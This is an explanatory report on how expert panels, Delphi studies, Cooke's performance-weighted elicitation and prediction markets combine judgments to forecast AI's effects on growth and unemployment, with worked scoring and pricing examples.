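# Expert Panels, Delphi Studies and Prediction Markets for Forecasting AI's Economic Effects

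## Three ways to turn many opinions into one forecast

Economic forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much the technology will change a country's output, its jobs and the division of its income. Treasuries need them to plan budgets and pensions, firms to plan hiring, and AI developers to judge how their products may affect other people's livelihoods. Making them takes knowledge of both computer science and economics, which few people have, so institutions usually combine many people's judgments. They can ask experts once and average the answers, take a panel through a fixed procedure in which members weigh evidence or one another's reasons, or reward people for accuracy by letting them trade or by scoring their forecasts.

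Most of the forecasts concern a few official statistics. GDP growth is the yearly change, after inflation, in the value of everything a country produces. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined, so TFP growth is the part of GDP growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts recent US growth at about 2.4% a year for GDP and 1% a year for TFP. The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 61.8% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026).

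### How far apart the estimates are

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. OECD economists estimated a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points every year in *Miracle or Myth?*. Their later paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimated that labor productivity (output per unit of work) would gain 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the countries most exposed to AI. Research on "explosive growth" considers far larger effects. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define this as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, and they see about an even chance that widespread automation will cause it by 2100.

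These figures do not even measure the same thing. Acemoglu's is a gain in productivity, while Erdil and Besiroglu give the probability of crossing a threshold by a date. But people who start from the same formula also end up far apart. Acemoglu relies on a result called Hulten's theorem, under which the economy-wide gain is roughly the share of activity that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024, and researchers at the MIT Stone Center, in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, set the two groups of inputs side by side:

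| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can automate at a profit | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on them | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years (the product of the four) | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The two columns differ by at most a factor of three on any single input, but these differences multiply to a factor of ten. A reader who found every line of either column reasonable would have no reason to expect a gap that large.

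*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, cites forecasts of AI's addition to annual growth that range from 0.1% to 30%. A range this wide makes it hard to write a budget. The commentary argues that a government that borrows against a windfall that never comes risks a debt crisis, while one that plans for small changes may face mass displacement with an unemployment system built for ordinary recessions.

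*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, models modest, substantial and extreme scenarios in which US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. It assigns no probabilities to them, so a finance minister could learn what each future would involve but would still need someone else's estimate of how likely each one is.

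### Two questions inside one number

Forecasting AI's effect on growth requires judging both how capable AI systems will become and how quickly, and with what result, firms and public services will use them. Karger and colleagues treat the mixing of these two questions as a central difficulty of the debate.

Two forecasters can give the same forecast of AI's effect on growth for different reasons. Suppose one thinks there is a 10% chance that AI can do most office work by 2030, which would add 5 points to annual growth, and that AI will otherwise add 0.2 points. Her average forecast is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68 points. The other thinks such AI is 60% likely but would add only 1 point, because adoption is slow. He also expects 0.2 points otherwise, so his forecast is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 points. In a survey with only a growth question, they would appear to agree exactly. But if such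 AI appeared next spring, she would raise her forecast to 5 points and he would raise his to 1.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute the spread in estimates of AI's economic effects largely to different assumptions about capability. AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, while most economists leave it out of their estimates. They also say the low estimates cover only the abilities of models such as GPT-4. That model dates from 2023 and its successors can do far more, so a ten-year estimate based on it works as a forecast only if AI stops improving.

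Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline because messy jobs resist full automation, physical inputs are scarce, and someone has to buy the extra output. They also note that growth of 4.7% a year is enough to double income in 15 years.

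One remedy is to ask about the parts separately. A conditional forecast predicts one outcome on the assumption that another event happens, such as growth in 2030 if AI can by then do most office work. The Anthropic team went further and did not ask the public about GDP. It asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how far it will work on its own, how much more productive it will make them, and how long a displaced worker needs to find a job. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that the typical answers, run through the team's model, imply GDP 10% higher by 2030 than without AI and unemployment of around 5%. The forecast therefore combines the respondents' beliefs about AI with economics supplied almost entirely by the economists who built the model.

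### One question, five methods

Whether US unemployment will exceed 8% in any month before 2031 is a question narrow enough to settle, and the threshold separates some existing positions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, whereas in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

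The question needs resolution criteria, the written rule and data source that decide how it is settled. Here the source would be the Bureau of Labor Statistics' seasonally adjusted unemployment rate, which was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. The rule has to cover missing months, since a government shutdown prevented the Bureau from collecting data for October 2025. The rate also excludes people who want a job but have stopped looking. In November, 5.5 million people outside the labor force wanted work. If AI led people to stop looking, labor force participation would fall and the answer could still be no.

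In an expert survey, specialists answer a question once, without conferring, and the organizers report the mean or median. If five economists answer 3%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 40%, the median is 10% and the mean is about 15%, or 50% higher. The wording of the question matters as much as the choice of average. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected unemployment of 5.0% in 2030, or 6.0% if AI progresses rapidly, but neither figure gives the chance that unemployment will exceed 8% in at least one month before then.

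Structured expert elicitation asks selected experts for numerical judgments under a fixed protocol that limits bias and sets in advance how to combine the answers. The organizers might first show the five economists that US unemployment has risen above 8% in four episodes since monthly figures began in 1948, or roughly one four-year period in five. They might then ask for a lowest and highest plausible value before a best guess, and test each economist on questions whose answers the organizers already know. If the economist at 40% did badly on the test and the protocol halved her weight in the average, the average would drop to about 12%, even if nobody changed an answer.

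In a Delphi study the panel answers anonymously in several rounds, and between rounds the organizers share a summary of the group's answers and reasons. The economist at 40% might write that AI agents are taking over office work faster than staff can retrain, and the one at 3% that unemployment has been falling. In the second round the answers become 5%, 9%, 10%, 14% and 25%. The median is still 10%, but the range has narrowed from 37 points to 20. The numbers alone do not show whether the panelists learned from each other or just drifted toward the middle.

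A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. A contract on this question pays $1 if unemployment exceeds 8% by the deadline and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% expects to profit on average by buying below 20 cents, and someone who thinks it is 5% expects to profit by selling above 5 cents. If the latest trade is at 12 cents, the forecast is only roughly 12%, because the price also reflects fees, the cost of tying up money until 2031 and the extra value of a dollar in a slump.

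In a prediction poll, participants state probabilities instead of trading. They can update their forecasts when they like and are scored on them, and a formula combines their answers. The formula typically gives more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It may then move the result away from 50%, on the theory that each participant has only part of the evidence and so gives a probability too close to 50%. For example, a weighted average of 12% might become 9%.

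### Scoring the answers

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% always scores 0.25. Suppose one forecaster puts the unemployment question at 10% and another at 40%. They score 0.01 and 0.16 if unemployment never passes 8%, and 0.81 and 0.36 if it does.

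Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term comes from chance, and no forecast can reduce it. The first term is zero only when q equals p, so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster states the true chance.

It also takes many questions to tell skill from luck. If the true chance was 20%, the forecaster who said 10% was closer and had the better expected score, 0.17 against 0.20. But one time in five the event happens and she scores far worse. If both forecasters kept making errors of the same size on similar, unrelated questions, it would take about 250 questions for her expected lead to be twice the typical variation due to chance.

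Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Among all the cases to which a well-calibrated person gives 20%, about one in five comes true. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because someone who answered 20% to every four-year unemployment question since 1948 would be well calibrated but would have given no warning of 2009.

For quantities such as inflation or job numbers, the standard measure of accuracy is mean absolute error, the average size of the misses, ignoring direction. A forecaster whose inflation forecasts are 0.2 points too high one month, 0.1 too low the next, and 0.3 too low the month after has a mean absolute error of 0.2 points. If the signs were kept, the misses would mostly cancel and she would look more accurate than she is.

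### Next month and 2050

On December 4, 2026, the Bureau reported that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), so their error of 96,000 was clear immediately. Forecasts of monthly inflation can be checked the same way. The agency, the definition and the publication date are all known beforehand, and a new result comes out every month. The one complication is that figures can be revised. The same release took 78,000 jobs off the September and October figures, so a well-written question specifies whether the first or the revised number counts.

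The unemployment question is harder to score. It can resolve yes in any month, but it can't resolve no until the December 2030 figure is published in 2031. If someone scored a batch of such questions in 2028, the resolved ones would mostly be those where the dramatic event had happened, which would make alarmed forecasters look more accurate than they are.

Forecasts of growth in 2050 can't be scored for more than two decades, and even then there will be only one result for the whole world economy, while a fair comparison of forecasters needs hundreds. Conditional forecasts are even harder to score, because if AI progresses slowly, nobody will ever learn whether the forecasts for rapid progress were accurate. The next few data releases won't help much either. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the divergence between the modest and extreme paths comes after 2027, and they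 note that the muted labor-market effects so far are consistent with either path.

People can still bet on nearer-term outcomes. Moll and Imas have bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would lose only if the world changed drastically, so a win would rule out only the most extreme predictions. It would not show whether a forecaster who expected 2% growth was more accurate than one who expected 10%.

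## How expert panels and Delphi studies combine judgments

Averaging several forecasts usually works better than picking one forecaster at random, and the reason is simple algebra. Suppose three economists forecast growth of 2%, 2.5% and 6%, and growth turns out to be 3%. Their mean forecast is 3.5%, which misses by half a point, so the group's squared error is 0.25. The economists' own squared errors are 1, 0.25 and 9, an average of 3.42. The squared distances of their forecasts from the group mean are 2.25, 1 and 6.25, an average of 3.17. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the group's squared error: 3.42 − 3.17 = 0.25.

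The same identity holds for any forecasts and any outcome:

*group error squared = average individual error squared − spread of the forecasts*

Each economist's error is her distance from the group mean plus the group mean's distance from the outcome. Squaring that sum gives the square of each part plus a term proportional to their product. That term averages to zero across the group because distances above and below the mean cancel, so the average squared error equals the group mean's squared error plus the spread of the forecasts. Since the spread is never negative, the group mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. The group mean may still do no better than the best member. Here the economist at 2.5% was exactly as close as the group, but nobody could have picked her out beforehand.

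Dalkey (1969) pointed out in *The Delphi Method* that the median is similarly guaranteed to be at least as close to the truth as half of the panel. Dalkey, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, tested groups of students on factual questions. Error kept falling as the groups grew to 29 people, the largest size he tried.

Now suppose that AI had pushed growth to 8%. The three forecasts and their spread stay the same, but the average individual squared error rises to 23.42, seven times its earlier value, and the group's rises to 20.25. Averaging still reduces the squared error by 3.17, but all three economists' forecasts were too low, so their errors could not cancel.

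Adding people to a panel doesn't remove the errors they share. If each forecaster's expected squared error is 4 and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasts has an expected squared error of 2.2, and the average of a thousand has one of 2.0. Economists who read the same papers and have all lived through decades of growth near 2% probably make correlated errors.

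### Errors that a panel shares

Some shared errors come from the choice of panelists. Dalkey doubted that anyone ever picks a small advisory group at random from all the available experts. If 80 of 100 economists expect 2% growth and 20 expect 6%, their mean forecast is 2.8%. If all 100 are invited to join a panel, and half of the optimists but only a quarter of the others accept, the panel has 10 optimists and 20 others, and its mean forecast is 3.3%. Inviting 1,000 economists would not reduce this bias.

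Others come from the way organizers ask the question. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the statistician Tony O'Hagan describes an exercise with about 180 people on his training courses. They estimated the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability of more than 2 million. People asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. A survey that asks about growth above 10% before growth above 3% could raise both answers in the same way.

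Answer categories can also distort judgments, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. O'Hagan asked a small group how likely China was to win fewer than 60 medals at the next Summer Olympics, and the average answer was 7.7%. When he split that category into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", the two together got 10.4%. The sample was too small to be conclusive, but when economists are asked to divide 100% among ranges of GDP growth, the choice of ranges could affect their forecasts.

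Experts also tend to be overconfident. In some studies, ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only 65% of the time. This may be partly because people don't distinguish between high probabilities. O'Hagan asked course participants how long to allow for a drive to Heathrow that normally takes 33 minutes. Some named a time they were 95% sure of beating, and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups started at about 90 minutes.

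### Delphi: anonymous rounds

Panelists who meet can correct one another's mistakes, but they can also spread them. Dalkey identified three problems with meetings: the person who talks most sways the group, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know; much of the conversation serves the members' own interests; and people feel pressure to agree. RAND researchers designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep the exchange of information while avoiding these problems, which is why its panelists stay anonymous. The group's answer is calculated from their final-round estimates, usually as the median.

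The RAND researcher Olaf Helmer, writing as Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version with four questionnaires. It works like this:

1. Each panelist gives an estimate.
2. The organizers send back the interquartile range, which is the middle half of the answers. Anyone outside it either revises or defends the estimate.
3. Panelists read the reasons for the outlying answers, reply to them and revise again if they wish.
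4. Panelists see the replies and give a final estimate.

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the best-known early Delphi trial, and *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* (Mukherjee, 2017) summarizes the numbers. Seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut US ammunition output to a quarter of its level. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, with a median of 200. After five rounds, a week apart, the answers ranged from 167 to 360, with a median of 276. Nobody could check whether 276 was a better answer than 200, and the panelists may have talked to each other between rounds.

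In 1968, to test whether agreement brings accuracy, Dalkey's team at RAND gave 14 groups of students from the University of California, Los Angeles about 350 almanac questions with known answers. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group estimate more accurate and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate. How much people changed their estimates between rounds depended on their distance from both the group median and the true answer, so some of them were probably responding to what they knew, not just drifting toward the median. Dalkey and Brown (1971) repeated the test with real forecasts in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*. Delphi worked at least as well on the 32 short-range predictions they could score as it had on almanac questions.

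*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) is the broadest review of the published experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple statistical combinations of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Leaving out ties, if Delphi made no difference and the studies were independent, 12 or more wins out of 14 would happen about 0.6% of the time, and five or more out of six would happen 11% of the time. The evidence that Delphi improves on discussion groups is therefore weaker than the evidence that it improves on simple statistical combinations. These counts do not measure how much accuracy Delphi adds.

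Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. They also warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original idea. Helmer intended the method for specialists who would argue through their reasons, but Dalkey tested it on students answering trivia. Sackman (1974), one of RAND's own researchers, concluded in *Delphi Assessment* that nobody should use the method until experiments had put it on a scientific footing. By then it had spread widely, largely because of a RAND study of future technology.

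### IDEA and SHELF: discussion with safeguards

Anonymity has a price, since experts who never meet can't cross-examine one another. Two later protocols bring discussion back between two rounds of estimates.

The steps of the IDEA protocol are to investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, Hemming describes how organizers recruit a diverse group, and each expert studies the problem alone and gives a private estimate. The organizers show everyone the anonymous results, and a facilitator leads a discussion. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the organizers combine these without requiring the experts to agree. Ecologists were among the early users because conservation projects can seldom pay for face-to-face sessions, according to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018). The protocol can be run remotely,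 as in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, where 76 participants in eight groups made estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef.

IDEA usually asks each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the two limits. An economist might answer 1%, 4%, 2.5% and "60% sure". To compare her answer with those of colleagues who chose other confidence levels, the organizers rescale every range to the same level. For 90%, they multiply the distance from her best guess to each limit by 90/60, which gives a range of 0.25% to 4.75%.

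Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. Suppose one economist's 90% range for growth is 1% to 3% and another's is 7% to 9%. Averaging the ends gives 4% to 6%, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead puts about half the probability on each economist's range, which preserves the disagreement. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that in 18 of 33 expert panels, averaging the ends produced ranges so badly calibrated that a standard statistical test rejected them. On AI, where some experts expect an ordinary decade and others expect explosive growth, averaging the ends would give a confident forecast that hardly anyone believes.

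In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the panel has to settle on one answer. O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield. In July 2014 O'Hagan used it for the UK Department of Health, with five experts who had one day to forecast how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The experts first read a dossier of evidence, so that they would not rely on whatever came to mind most easily, and practiced on a trial question. Then each wrote down a lowest and a highest plausible value. O'Hagan told them their limits were too narrow if they would believe a report that the true value lay just outside them. Each expert then gave a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and quartiles, which divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts. Asking for the limits first works against overconfidence,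 and the only anchors are the expert's own numbers.

The facilitator reveals the answers and opens the discussion only after all the experts have answered. At the end, the experts decide together what a "rational impartial observer" who had heard everything would believe, even if they still disagree with each other. In O'Hagan's experience, every panel has managed this. The final forecast then represents that observer's opinion, whereas it is unclear whose opinion an average represents, since no panelist may hold it.

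Reaching agreement can make a group overconfident. The 2014 panel put a 20% probability on a rise of more than 4% in the illness rate, although only one of the five experts had privately given a probability below 25%. The experts defended the lower figure, but the written record left out their reasons, and O'Hagan concedes that a reader would be right to wonder about it. He also advises organizers to take written views from people with very firm opinions instead of inviting them to the workshop. That makes a shared answer easier to reach, but a workshop on AI and growth would probably lose people at both extremes.

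### Cooke's classical model: weights that experts earn

The methods described so far count every panelist equally, or as much as colleagues find them persuasive. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts. In his classical model, they answer the questions of interest along with a set of seed questions, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each question, experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert who answers 1%, 2% and 5% for growth gives a 5% chance that it falls below 1%, a 45% chance of 1% to 2%, a 45% chance of 2% to 5% and a 5% chance of more than 5%.

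Over ten seed questions, about 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 of the true answers should fall in those four ranges. The calibration score measures how surprising the actual count is. With *N* questions, a share *s* of answers in each range and an expected share *p*, the organizers compute

*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four ranges of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and look up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least that large by chance, using the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score.

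In the table below, five of the ten answers fall outside Economist A's 5th-to-95th percentile ranges, when about one should. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly only 1.4% of the time. Economist B's count is about as good as ten questions allow.

| | Expected | Economist A | Economist B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
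| Between the 50th and 95th | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Above the 95th | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| *T* | | 10.62 | 1.50 |
| Calibration score | | 0.014 | 0.68 |
| Information score | | 1.16 | 0.13 |
| Calibration × information | | 0.016 | 0.09 |
| Weight | | 15% | 85% |

Narrower ranges get a higher information score. For each question, the score compares the expert's probabilities with those of someone who considers every value in a plausible interval equally likely. Suppose that for every question the interval is 0 to 10, A's percentiles are 2, 3 and 4, and B's are 1, 4 and 8. A's information score is 1.16 and B's is 0.13. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores. A's information score is about nine times B's, but A's calibration score is almost 50 times lower, so A gets less weight.

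Organizers normally add a cut-off, below which an expert gets no weight. They choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions, scoring it as if it were another expert. In practice, nearly all the weight tends to go to one or two people, according to Calleo's *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026). Of 453 experts in 45 published studies that Calleo reanalyzed, 75% had calibration scores below 0.05.

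The score depends only on which range the true value fell in, not on how far it was from the forecast. This matters for AI because an economist whose 95th percentile was 5% gets the same penalty whether growth is 5.1% or 25%.

### Do the weights work?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in all but one panel when scored on the seed questions used to set them, but reusing those questions favors performance weights. The forecasts of interest usually can't be checked, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights then beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels. A result this strong would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good.

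On questions that had not been used to set the weights, the product of calibration and information for the weighted forecasts was typically 1.44 times that for equal weights, compared with 3.36 times on the questions that had. The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. The weighted forecasts were about twice as informative, but their calibration scores were only 75% of those for equal weights. A finance ministry that wants to know how bad a slump could get might reasonably prefer equal weights.

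Critics have objected that earlier tests scored the combined forecasts by the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this may favor Cooke's method. Splitting the questions doesn't remove that objection. Better evidence comes from an analysis of 62 older studies by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke cite. In 74% of 75 million test predictions, the weighted panel's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's. This comparison avoids the objection because Cooke's formula doesn't reward closeness to the truth. However, the predictions overlap heavily, so the evidence is much weaker than 75 million suggests.

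Other researchers found less benefit from weighting experts by their performance on seed questions. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights and predicted the missing answer. The weighted predictions were better than equally weighted ones in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage in a later analysis of 40.

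Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against any method that learns from results. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts get equal weight, and their average is a correct 50%. If one tail is left out, the first expert looks four times as credible on the remaining nine tosses, so the weighted forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. A missing head also gets only 32%. Over all ten tosses, this makes the weighted forecast look about 100 times worse than it was. The objection is sound and weakens the negative results, but it doesn't show that the gain from weighting is large.

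Calleo's simulations suggest that the cut-off may be the weak part of score-based weighting. In simulated panels that included badly calibrated experts, weighting experts in proportion to their scores reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. The gain nearly disappeared when an optimized cut-off concentrated the weight on one or two experts.

None of this shows which protocol is best overall. That would take an experiment that randomly assigned many real experts to Delphi, SHELF or Cooke's method and asked them questions in their own field whose answers could later be checked. O'Hagan explains that researchers have considered such an experiment impractical.

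### Seed questions for an economy changed by AI

The success of Cooke's method depends on having enough seed questions that resemble the question of interest. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen's view that a panel probably needs more than ten, and notes that each question takes up the experts' time.

For forecasts of growth or employment in a normal decade, organizers can base seed questions on past growth rates from various countries and periods. One panel on oil markets and growth used 20 seed questions, including average GDP growth for the OECD and for the world in three periods. But such numbers are correlated, and Calleo estimates that the 20 questions carried only as much information as about 11 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. If every pair has a correlation of at least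 0.25, even an unlimited number gives no more information than about 15 independent questions.

This problem is worse when forecasting AI's economic effects, because almost everything of interest depends on one unknown, the speed of AI progress and adoption. Suppose organizers ask ten seed questions about AI use, investment and productivity over the next year, and adoption turns out faster than most people expected. A careful economist might find two answers between her 5th and 50th percentiles, five between her 50th and 95th, and three above her 95th. Her calibration score would be 0.036, so a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude her for one misjudgment that affected all ten answers. If the organizers treated the ten questions as worth five or six independent ones, the same ratio as in the oil panel, her score would be 0.20. Without that correction, most of the weight goes to whoever guessed the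 speed of adoption correctly, perhaps by luck.

Organizers could reduce the overlap by asking about older technologies, such as how fast firms adopted electric motors or computers. Those answers depend less on the speed of AI, but they also reveal less about who understands it, and historians would have an advantage. Questions about ordinary GDP growth favor experts who expect the future to look like the past, which is the assumption in dispute. Seed questions can still help identify which experts are better at forecasting AI adoption over the next year or two. For growth in 2040, there is little basis for weighting experts unequally, and the choice of whom to invite probably matters more than the formula that combines their answers.

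## What a prediction market price means

Cooke's method weights experts by their test scores. In a prediction market, traders influence the price in proportion to the money they are willing to risk, without anyone assigning weights. The price moves until buying and selling balance.

### One contract from listing to settlement

Kalshi, a US exchange that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission licensed in 2020, runs a market on each month's inflation figure. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes the market for April 2025 as it stood on May 7, six days before the official release. One of its contracts paid $1 if consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% over the month. Every contract has a Yes side and a No side. The exchange takes neither, so for each person who buys Yes, someone else has to buy No.

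A maker posts an offer, and a taker accepts one. The order book lists the offers still open. On May 7 a taker could buy Yes at 32 cents or No at 72 cents. The prices add up to more than $1 because makers leave a gap, called the spread, between the prices at which they will buy and sell. Someone who thought 32 cents was too much could post an offer to buy Yes at 30 cents, which other users would see as a chance to buy No at 70 cents. That would save 2 cents, but perhaps nobody would accept it. Kalshi's website displayed 28% because the last trade had been at 28 cents.

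Makers were offering 105 Yes contracts at 32 cents. If one taker bought them all, she would put up 32 cents per contract and the makers 68 cents. The exchange would hold the full dollar as collateral, so neither side would have to trust the other to pay later. Through April 2025 Kalshi charged takers a fee of 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) per contract, where *P* is the price in dollars, and it began charging makers afterward. The fee on 105 contracts comes to $1.60, so the taker would expect a profit only if she thought the chance of Yes was above 33.5%.

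The contract settled on May 13, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that prices had risen 0.2% in April. Holders of No collected $1 per contract and holders of Yes got nothing. The outcomes of other events are easier to dispute. On Polymarket, a rival exchange that runs on a blockchain, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final if nobody disputes it within two hours. Disputed cases can go to a vote. Gebele and Matthes (2026) point out in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that the collateral stays locked until this process ends, even if everyone already knows the answer.

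### From a ladder of prices to a distribution

Exchanges often list contracts at several thresholds for the same number. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) uses their prices to calculate the probability of each outcome. The Federal Reserve sets its interest rate as a range a quarter of a point wide, and Kalshi lists contracts on the top of that range after each meeting. On July 22, 2025, the contract for "above 4.00%" after the December meeting had last traded at $0.40, and the one for "above 4.25%" at $0.22.

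Buying Yes on the first contract and No on the second would cost $1.18. At least one of the two must pay $1, whatever the Fed does. Both pay only if the top of the range is exactly 4.25%, so the other 18 cents is the price of a second dollar in that case. The prices therefore imply an 18% chance of a range of 4.00% to 4.25%, a 22% chance of a higher one and a 60% chance of a lower one.

Subtracting the prices of contracts at each pair of neighboring thresholds gives the whole probability distribution, which can be used to calculate the mean. For GDP growth, a ladder of these contracts could show whether traders expect a steady 2% or see a small chance of 8%, which a consensus forecast of 2.2% would not show.

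The method works worst at the extremes, where contracts trade rarely and the last price may be days old. If news pushes "above 4.00%" down to 20 cents while nobody trades "above 4.25%", which still shows 22, subtracting the second price from the first gives a probability of −2%. To prevent this, Diercks and colleagues start from the most likely outcome and work outward, never giving a higher threshold a greater probability than a lower one. That removes negative probabilities, but the old prices still distort the tails. If two prices are each wrong by 2 cents, the difference between them can also be wrong by 4. And because Kalshi's prices run in whole cents from 1 to 99, they can't express a chance of one in a thousand.

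### Whose belief the price represents

The five hypothetical economists in the first section put the chance of US unemployment above 8% at 3%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 40%. Suppose each has $100 and they trade with one another instead of answering a survey. The price will depend on how much each is willing to risk.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) works out the market price when traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected profit. Each trader spends their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. In a market of five economists with $100 each, only the one who puts the probability at 40% buys Yes at 20 cents, and her $100 buys 500 contracts. The other four spend their $400 on No at 80 cents, which also buys 500. The two sides balance, so the price is 20 cents, although the mean belief is about 15% and the median is 10%.

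In Manski's model, the price equals the share of the money held by people who think the event is more likely than the price suggests. It does not depend on how much more likely they think it is. At a price of 20 cents, the optimists, who hold 20% of the money, could be certain that the event will happen while everyone else puts its probability just under 20%. The mean belief is then about 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Or the optimists could put the probability just above 20% while everyone else thinks the event is impossible, which gives a mean of about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In general, a price *p* is compatible with any mean belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², which at 50 cents is a range of 25% to 75%.

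Few people bet everything they have, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model of more cautious traders. They assumed log utility, under which doubling one's wealth is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, and losing all of it is intolerable. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* then buys this many contracts at price *p*, where a negative number means buying No:

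*y*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Demand is proportional to the gap between belief and price, so the market balances only when the gaps cancel out. If beliefs are unrelated to wealth, this happens only when the price equals the mean belief. The five economists' market would settle at 15.2 cents.

If traders' wealth is correlated with their beliefs, the price is the mean belief weighted by wealth. If the economist who believes 40% had $500 instead of $100, the price would rise to 26 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that this weighting could improve accuracy, because people who have shown good judgment in the past may have grown rich from it. That argument is weaker for questions without precedent, such as how fast an economy grows once AI can do most office work.

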